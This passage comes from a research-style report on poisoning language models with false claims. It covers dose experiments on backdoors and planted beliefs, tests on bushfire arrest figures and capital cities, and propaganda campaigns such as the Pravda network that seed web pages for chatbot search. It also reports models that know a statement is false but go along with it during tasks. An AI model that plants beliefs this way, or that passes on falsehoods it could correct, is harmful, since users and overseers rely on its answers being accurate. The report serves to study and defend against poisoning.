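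*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% at a poison rate of 0.001%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Clinical reviewers rated the harm without knowing which model had written each passage.

The 4.8% rise is modest and covers harmful answers in general, so it does not show that the poisoned models reliably asserted any one falsehood. It also cannot be compared directly with the 11-point shift, which was measured on questions about a single pair of brands. The unchanged benchmark scores are probably more important, because a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the poisoning. NYU Langone's account mentions GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the simulated attack was on the Pile, so the result does not measure those products.

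### Falsehoods in continued pretraining

The largest changes came when false statements made up most of the new training text. Churina and colleagues continued pretraining four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using only statements about 52 well-established facts. In the false versions, the tiger was the fastest animal, Marseille was the capital of France, and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They wrote each claim in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries, so that the models would not just learn one sentence.

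When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to between 5% and 9% of questions. When 50% were false, they gave it to between 27% and 33%. The rate passed 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false, and it peaked at about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for the whole range from 50% to 100% false statements, which overstates the effect at 50%.

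These doses are very high. A full run had 12,000 steps of up to 1,024 tokens each, or as much as 236,000 tokens per fact. Answers tended to stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. When every statement was false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. The paper equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but 1,000 steps of 1,024 tokens would be about a million.

The sudden flips resemble the jump that Souly and colleagues found between 100 and 250 documents. If there is a threshold, a small amount of false text can appear harmless in a test and still bring a model close to changing its answer. Graf and colleagues' results rise more smoothly, but they are averages over many questions, which can hide abrupt changes in individual answers.

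The heavy training also damaged the models in other ways. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply in every poisoned condition. Early in training, models asked to justify a planted answer invented plausible reasons, such as that helium has four protons. Later, their explanations broke down into repetition. The false answers carried over only partly to questions in Russian, which more often produced an unclear reply. A developer would probably notice damage on this scale, but a smaller planted claim might leave no such signs.

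For a single obscure ruling, the share of false text could easily reach 90%, even though no developer would knowingly train a model on a corpus that false. If the only commentary on a case in a legal corpus misreports what the court held, all the commentary on that case is false. The model would still see it only a few times, whereas Churina and colleagues repeated each claim in hundreds of examples. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of heavy repetition, but not whether one false article in an otherwise accurate corpus would be enough to change what a model asserts.

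### Does true text protect a fact?

Competition from true text could explain why a backdoor is easier to plant than a false belief. Clean pages never mention a secret trigger, so they don't contradict it. A false claim about the capital of France, however, would have to outweigh the many pages that name it correctly. If so, obscure subjects, such as minor rulings and little-known agencies, should be the easiest to falsify.

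Tian and Rizoiu tested true statements against false ones by continuing the training of two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters) on text that included 465 true statements about each country's capital. For 11 countries in each of three runs, they added false statements that named another city. With 500 false statements per country, the true capital stayed ahead in 15 of the 33 cases in each model. With 1,000, the false capital was ahead in all 33 cases in both models.

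At the lower dose, roughly equal numbers of true and false statements produced roughly equal support for the two answers in the smaller model. The model began with a strong preference for the true capitals, but by the end that preference had almost vanished, even where the true capital still came out ahead.

Clean text on other subjects gave no such protection. In a related test, Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models further on text that left out the affected countries, and the number of prompts that drew the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about those countries did suppress the false answers. Text that contradicts a planted fact seems to suppress it, whereas more text on other subjects does not, although clean training did weaken the language-switching backdoor.

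The capitals experiment is a limited guide to poisoning on the web. Doubling the number of false statements changed both their total and their ratio to the true ones, so the result cannot show which mattered. False documents also made up about 21% of the training tokens at the lower dose and 35% at the higher one, far more than an outsider could expect to supply to a general corpus. The correct capitals must have appeared many times in the models' original pretraining data, but this did not prevent the false statements from changing what the models asserted. Text may have more influence when it appears late in training, which would make continued pretraining a particularly good stage at which to plant a claim.

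Churina and colleagues, however, found that concrete, commonly mentioned facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones, the reverse of what simple competition would predict. The study tested only 52 facts, so a few unusual questions could account for this. Another possible explanation is that common facts tend to have familiar wrong answers, such as "tiger" or "ball", which a model can easily learn to substitute.

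The novelty of a false fact also affects how well a model retains it. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) injected invented facts into models and tested how well they lasted. Models were least likely to forget moderately novel facts, which neither agreed completely with what they had already learned nor looked random. A false holding attributed to a real court might be one of these, because most of the sentence would be familiar and only one detail new. This is an inference, since the finding does not concern legal claims.

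These results support a narrower version of the theory. It seems to take more false statements to displace a fact when the training data contains more true statements about it. But a subject's obscurity does not by itself predict how easily a model will learn a falsehood about it. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to count how often a fact appears in the pretraining corpus and then test how many false statements it takes to overturn it.

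### Would these doses work on the largest models?

None of these experiments used a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth as many as Olmo 3. They also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, but only by fine-tuning it, and it was already old when they published in October 2025. Tian and Rizoiu's largest model has 48 billion parameters, with only 3 billion active at a time. After continued training with 1,000 false statements per capital, that model favoured the false answer in 95.8% of direct probes.

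The trends with model size also differ between these studies. Souly and colleagues needed the same number of documents for larger models as for smaller ones. Graf and colleagues' larger models lost more of the planted preference in instruction tuning. Churina and colleagues' largest model gave the most false answers under the heaviest poisoning. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size for belief manipulation, and suggest that their models may have trained on too little text to show one.

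Outsiders cannot repeat a commercial model's pretraining to measure how much false text it takes to change what the model asserts. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several poison rates in a full training run and check which ones remain in the finished assistant. To test misinformation, developers would also have to plant harmless false claims without a trigger, since a backdoor's survival is weak evidence of whether a false belief would survive.

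## What does a model do with a planted claim about the law or an institution?

A planted claim can affect a model's summaries and decisions even when the model answers direct questions about it correctly. A model can also give the false answer to every direct question but rarely use it in a decision. Most of the experiments on dose relied on direct questions, but people who use models for research often ask for a briefing, a summary or a recommendation instead. Tian and Rizoiu tested these indirect uses, and their study of the Australian bushfires is the closest experiment so far to a test of a planted claim about the law.

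### The bushfire arrests

During the fires, Facebook posts claimed that 183 arsonists had been arrested. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit deliberately. Another 53 faced action for allegedly breaching total fire bans, and 47 for allegedly discarding cigarettes or matches. The police release of 6 January 2020, which the local news site The Beagle reprinted as *Police take legal action against more than 180 people so far* (2020), covered 205 offences since 8 November 2019 and defined legal action as anything from a caution to a criminal charge.

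The next day, News Corp reported the figure of 183 under the headline "Arson arrest toll soars", according to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021). Donald Trump Jr. tweeted that police had arrested more than 180 alleged arsonists, and posts on Facebook and Instagram repeated the claim, which AAP FactCheck rated false.

Tian and Rizoiu further trained a small open model on 100 passages from such Facebook posts, and other copies of it on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral background text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the 256,000 training tokens. The paper calls the model Qwen3.5 in its main text but Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, in its appendices. The researchers trained each version three times, using different random seeds to vary the chance details of training. They then gave every model 12 requests for summaries, interpretations,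 opinions and public briefings. No request contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. Two annotators labelled the answers without knowing which text each model had been trained on, and agreed on every label in the table.

| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving a wrong number of people charged over deliberate fires |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
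| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 arrest claims came in reply to requests that did not mention arson. Briefings were the most affected. The claim appeared in 7 of 9 briefings from models trained on the false posts and in none from other models. The effect ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 across training runs.

Of the 15 false answers, 7 gave the number 183. The others included figures such as 13, 18 and 133, as in a briefing that said "13 people were arrested for arson". A fact-checker who searched the answers for the original number would have missed more than half of the false ones. Models trained on the corrected posts usually referred to charges rather than arrests, but often changed the number from 24 to 14. A model this small often gets figures wrong, whether or not the source is accurate.

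### A false verb beside a correct number

The Facebook posts were wrong about both the number of people and what police had done to them. To separate the two errors, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that paired each number with each legal description. They again trained three models on each version and asked each model four questions, which gives 12 answers per row.

| Number in the training text | Legal wording in the training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
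|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Models learned the arrest claim from the wording, and the number made almost no difference. Models trained on the charges wording never claimed arrests, even when the text gave the inflated count. Those trained on "arrests for arson" never described the 24 as people charged over alleged fires. On a second set of 12 questions, models trained on the arrest wording claimed arrests in at least 14 of 36 answers with either count, while those trained on the charges wording never did.

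A legal claim can therefore be false because of its verb, even when every name, date and figure is right. The error in this case is fairly mild. Police often arrest people before charging them, so "24 people were arrested for arson" is much closer to the truth than the same sentence with 183. Errors in other legal verbs matter more. A summary can say that a court upheld a ruling when it only declined to hear the appeal, or that an agency found a violation when it only opened an inquiry.

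Careful human writers make this mistake too. Snopes' *Were ‘Nearly 200’ People Arrested for Deliberately Starting Australia Bushfires?* (2020) debunked the arson story but said that 183 people "have been charged", although the police figure included cautions. CNN (2020) correctly reported that the legal actions ranged from cautions to charges.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a decision that depended only on the number. They asked the models from the first experiment how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. Early in training, 22 of 48 replies from the models trained on false posts gave 183. By the end only 3 did, but wrong threshold results had risen from 78 to 86 of 96 because many replies now gave 133, which also exceeds both thresholds. The models trained on neutral text ended with 68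 wrong results, and those trained on corrected posts with 48. No final model gave the correct 24, so much of the error did not come from the posts.

When the question included the correct legal categories, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false posts made the arrest claim, although three still gave a wrong count. This suggests that an accurate source in the prompt can override what the model learned in training, at least for this claim. The bushfire study covers one family of claims in one small model, with three training runs per condition, so its percentages should not be applied to commercial chatbots.

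### From a false answer to a wrong decision

To measure how a false fact affects decisions more precisely, Tian and Rizoiu designed a game called Guess the Capital. The players were their models trained on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and control models trained on the same number of true statements. The game worked as follows:

1. A board shows eight cities: the country's true capital, the planted false one and six others.
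2. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the capital is one of four named cities. The model answers from memory and does not see the board.
3. Each city has its own pattern of seven expected answers. A fixed rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers.

Any two cities' patterns differ on four questions, so one wrong answer cannot change the pick. The rule stays the same for every model, which means that a different pick can only come from different answers. Three of the eight patterns on a board for France might look like this:

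| City | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Berlin | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rome | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 distinguish Paris from Berlin. The rule prefers Berlin only if the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of them, or to two and Berlin then wins a tie-break that weighs how strongly the model favoured each answer. If the model gives Berlin's answers to questions 1 and 2 and Paris's to 5 and 6, its answers differ from those for Paris, Berlin and Rome on two questions each, and the tie-break may pick Rome. A model whose answers are split between a true and a false fact can therefore produce an answer that nobody planted.

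The table shows results for eight models after 1,000 false statements per country, averaged over five training runs. The arrows point from the control models' results to the poisoned models' results.

| Model | False answer on direct probes, after poisoning | False capital picked in the game | True capital picked in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
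| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models favoured the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct probes, but picked it in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls. The forgiving rule explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model answered in line with the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with about 28% for its controls. Much of the falsehood's effect was already lost when the question changed from naming a capital to judging a list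 of cities.

In most of the models, accuracy fell by more than picks of the planted answer rose. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, and picks of the planted capital account for only 10.3 of those points. Counting only the planted answers would therefore underestimate the damage.

Passing a direct probe did not rule out an effect either. At half the dose, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in almost half of the cases. These apparently unharmed facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct pick became the planted one in the smallest model, and 12 of 18 in the next smallest. Two control models with different random seeds differed in this way on only about three boards at the smallest size and one or two at the next.

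Asking the model to write out an intermediate step can also bring the falsehood back. Tian and Rizoiu asked for the currency used in a country's capital. One poisoned model correctly gave the Chilean peso when it answered immediately, but when it had to name Chile's capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 questions to three such models, naming the capital first produced the false city's currency, continent or other detail 63 times, while immediate answers did so once and the control models never did. Only four questions passed all the researchers' checks that a model knew the necessary facts, so the test shows that the error can occur but not how common it is. This error is especially relevant to AI agents, which write down intermediate findings and reuse them.

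Results can also depend on how a direct question is asked. After 128 false statements per country, a Llama model named the false capital in 6 of 12 replies when asked for a city, but in 11 of 12 when asked for a full sentence. Broad benchmarks are even less sensitive. In another test, the researchers taught a model that the spleen is on the right side of the body. The model failed all 12 direct questions about the spleen's position, but correctly answered the only two on that topic in MMLU, a general knowledge test of more than 14,000 questions. Its overall MMLU score fell by eight points, but a control model trained on true statements lost nearly as much.

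The doses of planted text were heavy, and all the models are small by current standards. The results show that a model's direct answers can be inconsistent with its decisions, but the size of the gap in a large commercial model is unknown.

### Does retraining on the truth repair the damage?

Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct a poisoned model by training it on true statements. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model whose training text had contained only false statements about the chosen countries. After retraining, it preferred the true capital on 96.4% to 100% of direct probes, but its accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cities. Control models given the same retraining scored 88.4%.

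The false capitals do not explain this failure. The game ended on the planted city on only 25 of 825 boards, and the models answered "true" about half the time whatever the correct answer was. They had also scored between 81% and 94% in the game before the retraining. Correcting the facts seems to have destroyed the poisoned models' ability to answer this kind of question, while leaving it intact in models that had never been poisoned.

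The damage was much smaller when the original training text contained true statements alongside the false ones, as web text usually would for a well-known fact. In that case, retraining restored 98.8% of the direct answers, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Traces of the falsehood still remained. When the researchers told them to use the false capital, these models used it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for control models after the same retraining.

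The severe loss appeared in one model, with one kind of fact and three training runs. In similar tests on other models, the controls also lost the ability to play after retraining, so those losses cannot be attributed to poisoning. The finding gives developers a reason to test more than the corrected fact after a repair, but it is weak evidence that repairs generally fail.

### How deeply does a planted fact take hold?

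Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that planted facts carried over to other tasks much more readily. They use "belief" to mean that the model applies the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as true statements. They tried to make the planted facts as convincing as possible because they wanted to develop a tool for AI safety research.

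For each of 24 false facts, researchers generated about 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed a 2022 abortion amendment, which they actually rejected. Another was that the drug Relyvrio had won unanimous approval in a US Food and Drug Administration process. Its real approval was controversial, and the drug later left the market.

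The trained models used the false facts in practical tasks such as writing code, and in rough calculations several steps removed from the claim itself. They usually stuck to all but some of the least plausible facts when told they had just been trained on something false, and when another model pointed out contradictions over four rounds of debate. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference. For example, a reasoning model trained to give 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes raised the usual 350°F in its reasoning but still answered 450°F.

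Plausibility mattered most, and claims that contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were fragile. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish true statements from planted ones using a model's internal activity. The classifiers identified most planted facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A false court ruling or agency decision is more like these plausible events than like a false law of physics, so it may be among the harder falsehoods to detect this way.

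The variety of the documents probably explains much of the difference from the capitals game. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, the models did about as well on direct questions but used the false fact less in indirect tasks. Tian and Rizoiu's statements about capitals used only five sentence templates, which is closer to the paraphrase condition. If this comparison holds across two quite different experiments, a campaign that describes the same false ruling in news reports, commentary and guides could affect a model's reasoning more than one that repeats a single sentence.

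Models learned the false claims about equally well whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. On some tests, they learned the claims less well when everyday wording replaced technical language. If the same holds for legal text, a false account of a ruling would not need to appear to come from the court for a model to learn it.

When the researchers put falsehoods in the prompt instead, the models used them in tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make models hold to such falsehoods more firmly by training them to treat facts listed in their instructions as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still abandoned the falsehoods in longer arguments. Challenging a chatbot's answer may therefore work better if the falsehood came from a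 page it looked up than if it came from training, though neither study tested web search.

The doses were again large, with the false facts typically beginning to take hold after one to five million training tokens. All of this training took place after the model was finished. The study shows how deeply a model can absorb a planted claim when someone controls its training, but an outsider who posts web pages doesn't have that control.

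### When a model can correct a claim but doesn't

A false claim can also get into a report through a model that has learned the truth. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then as part of a routine task. The tasks supplied some background, specified the output and discouraged unrequested comments. The researchers counted a correction as suppressed if the model corrected the statement when it appeared alone but went along with it in the task.

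| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected during a task | Suppressed, as a share of those corrected alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

The other four models fell between these extremes. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain suppression, since Claude corrected nearly every statement when it was presented on its own but left almost a third uncorrected during tasks. The test is also weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues prepared up to ten versions of the task for each statement, and the median number of attempts before a model went along was between one and four. The instruction not to add comments also gave the models a reason not to correct the statements. OpenAI and Anthropic have released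 newer models since.

To find the cause, the researchers examined 134 cases in an open Qwen model. Its internal signals of surprise at the false words were nearly the same in both settings, but during a task its early layers gave those words only about 60% as much attention. The researchers conclude that the model detects the error but does not act on it. Adjusting its internal activity towards correction while it wrote raised the correction rate on the test cases from zero to 58.2%, which supports the idea that the knowledge was available. The internal measurements come from one small model, so the explanation may not hold for the commercial ones.

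Step-by-step reasoning reduces the problem only slightly. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi asked models questions with false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge (*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, 2026). Reasoning models were 2% to 11% more accurate than other models, but still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions.

Models seem particularly likely to accept a falsehood that fills a gap in the task. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to work out a total in dollars for a problem that gave no prices. It replied that the total could not be determined when the question included an irrelevant detail about where the seller was born, but calculated $42 without comment when the question included an invented price of $3. In other cases, models attributed an invented figure to the source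 passage, writing "The passage states" before it. In a legal memo, the same mistake would make a user's false assumption look like a quotation from the statute.

Asking a model whether a claim is true is therefore a different test from asking it to write a briefing based on the claim. If a lawyer's request for a memo includes a planted misreading of a ruling, the model may write a fluent memo based on it, even if the model has not been poisoned and would have corrected the misreading if asked.

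### Statutes, rulings and case citations

No published study appears to have planted false statutes, rulings or case citations in a legal model's training data and measured the effect. Two studies instead supplied false legal material with the question, which is closer to retrieval manipulation than to data poisoning. *J&H* (2025) inserted false legal knowledge into prompts that asked models to choose the right crime for the facts of Chinese criminal cases. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) rewrote legal background so that it pointed indirectly to a wrong answer, for example by changing the date or scope of a rule.

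The nearest evidence on false law in training data concerns official mistakes. The European Union sometimes publishes an act with an error and later issues a corrigendum, a notice correcting it. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for these errors in EurlexResources, a public collection used to train legal models. Of 2,082 corrected passages that could be checked, 1,989 (95.5%) still contained the error. In a random sample of 100, 46 of the corrections changed something significant, such as the meaning, a figure or the scope of a rule. For example, the erroneous French version of one directive required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two.

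Gracia asked five open models 59 questions whose answers depended on such corrections. In 57% of the replies, the models gave neither version. When they gave one of the two, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time (uncertainty range 31% to 60%). A model said it did not know in only one of the 295 replies. When the models were shown both passages without labels, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When the passages were dated and labelled to show which was the corrigendum, the four larger models picked correctly at least 99% of the time.

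These results do not show that the errors in the collection caused the wrong answers. Gracia found that a model trained on legal text was no more likely to prefer the erroneous wording than the general model it came from. The study has a single author, whose company sells related tools. An AI model made nearly all the classifications, and a law student checked only some examples. Still, the side-by-side test suggests that planted legal claims pose a difficulty, because two versions of a provision can both read like genuine law. The models could tell which one applied only when given the date and status of each.

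## Who is trying to plant claims in chatbot answers, and does it work through training or through search?

Governments, businesses and protesters publish pages hoping that chatbots will repeat them, and some of these attempts have worked. If a chatbot repeats a new claim within days or links to the planted page, it very probably found the claim through search. A false answer with neither clue could come from training, hallucination or a search result that the chatbot did not cite.

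### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign uses a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network, or Portal Kombat. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. Viginum found 147 sites aimed at places in Russia and Ukraine, the oldest dating from 2013. Another 41 appeared in 2022 for Russian speakers in Ukraine, and five more in June 2023 for Western countries that supported Ukraine. By April 2024, the total had reached 224.

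The network copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes almost nothing itself, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and it publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, is a web developer from Crimea whom the EU sanctioned in July 2025, the Czech news site Centrum.cz reports. According to the same article, the public broadcaster NDR investigated the German edition, counted more than 800,000 articles in three years and traced 80% of the sources to Telegram channels. The German edition averaged 100 articles a day in June 2026, compared with about 730 a day implied by the three-year total, so its output seems to have fallen sharply.

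Few people read the sites, which averaged 31,000 visits a month in November 2023. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the intended audience might be machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that language models will pick it up. Its researchers referred only to a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But a 2026 threat report from the EU's foreign service, the EEAS, treats LLM grooming as an established fact.

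The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and 33% of the answers repeated the falsehood. Many accounts of this audit said that Russia had got its propaganda into the models' training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) made this claim in its headline, although the NewsGuard statement it quoted referred to "the retrieved data" of chatbots.

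The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* makes the same mistake and also says that chatbots echoed at least 207 false claims. NewsGuard tested only 15 stories, so 207 is presumably the number of false claims the network had published. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, now defines LLM grooming as making unreliable content part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". The audit therefore shows that chatbots repeated the network's stories, but it is not evidence that any model had learned them in training.

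The Pravda network also reaches chatbots through sites that people trust more. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found links to it in Wikipedia articles and in the Community Notes that users attach to posts on X. A Wikipedia sentence sourced to a Pravda page could affect a chatbot through training or search, since developers train on Wikipedia and chatbots also look it up.

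### Why the audits disagree

Later tests have produced very different figures. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each question 32 times and collecting 416 answers in all. NDR tried 30 questions in 2026. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet under EU sanctions. Euronews reported the Demos results in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

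Two more studies appeared in autumn 2026. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude and Mistral on claims that mainstream media had hardly covered, and published the results in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence examined 31,739 answers to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* summarises that study.

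| Test | Subject of the questions | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Answers repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims linked to the Kremlin | Answers supporting the claim | 5% |
| The same | The same | Answers linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| NDR, 2026 | 30 questions | Cases in which a chatbot cited Pravda | 2 |
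| Demos, July 2026 | Stories from one sanctioned outlet | Answers that could serve propaganda | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers repeating the claim | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| NATO centre, November 2026 | Elections in Latvia and Sweden | Pravda's share of all citations to hostile states' sources | 1% |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard and wrote five about narrow claims found only in Pravda stories, such as details about biological laboratories in Armenia. Three more questions concerned falsehoods that major media had widely debunked. Pravda links appeared in 20 of the 160 answers to the narrow questions and 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's, but in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims.

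Nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but hardly ever linked to Pravda.

Even NewsGuard's questions do not always produce Pravda links. Alyukov and colleagues show in an appendix that one question, whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, produced none. In an informal retest published in November by the University of Technology Sydney (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called the story false and pointed to fact-checkers. When a falsehood is well publicised, fact-checks give chatbots better sources to find.

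The language of a question also has a large effect on which sources chatbots cite. In the NATO study, 34.6% of answers to Russian questions about Latvia cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. Loaded wording increased the figure further. Such sources appeared in 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights.

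Scoring accounts for much of the remaining difference. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the chatbot went on to doubt it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, far below the headline figures of 70% and 71%. Demos would have reported a much higher number if it had also counted the 30.9% of answers that discussed the subject without telling the reader that a sanctioned outlet was involved.

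Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a story as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. They also criticise it for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules. Without these, nobody can work out how much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from scoring and how much from the questions or the chatbots.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda links to data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable text that a few planted pages dominate. The term comes from research on search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that search the web. If only Pravda has written about a supposed laboratory, a chatbot that looks it up will find Pravda's articles.

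In July 2026, Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says the capture never happened. Russian state media reported it, and mainstream outlets ignored it. In one of its questions, GDI asked Mistral about the capture eight times. Some answers said there was no evidence for it, some attributed the claim to the ministry with or without a caveat, and others presented it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Both models almost certainly retrieved the claim through search, because they referred to a very recent event and named their sources.

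The study by Alyukov and colleagues contrasts data voids with grooming and finds "little evidence" for grooming. But a propagandist can fill a void on purpose, and an invented story creates its own void because nobody else has reason to write about it. Lawfare describes both accidental exposure to such stories and deliberate attempts to plant them. A data void explains why a search turns up a false page, but not whether anyone wrote the page for chatbots.

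The study also could not rule out an effect on training, because the researchers looked for links, and a model that had learned a falsehood could repeat it without one. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used Pravda links to do so. The researchers doubt that the other 17 were hallucinations, because several chatbots supported the same claims and none invented web addresses. However, chatbots could agree on a falsehood either because they found the same page or because they had trained on similar text.

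When reliable information on a topic is scarce, blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough to keep false claims out of a chatbot's answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but one likely reason is that other pages carried the same claims.

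The Pravda network may also be less important than its fame suggests. Of the 4,531 citations to hostile states' sources in the NATO study, only 44 were to the network. The Russian foreign ministry, the state news agency Sputnik and older Russian-language sites were cited far more often. These sources existed long before chatbots, which raises the separate question of how state-controlled media affect a model's training.

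The strongest evidence that planted claims work through search comes from the Demos study. Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in cryptocurrency mining at state power plants, using an article from the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice as its source. The researchers call the tactic "RAG poisoning", according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents, so Demos itself attributes the result to search.

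### An Israeli contract for "GPT framing"

Russian campaigns rarely publish their plans, but the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who try to influence American opinion on behalf of a foreign government to register and file their contracts with the Justice Department. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025. The firm was working for Israel through the public relations company Havas.

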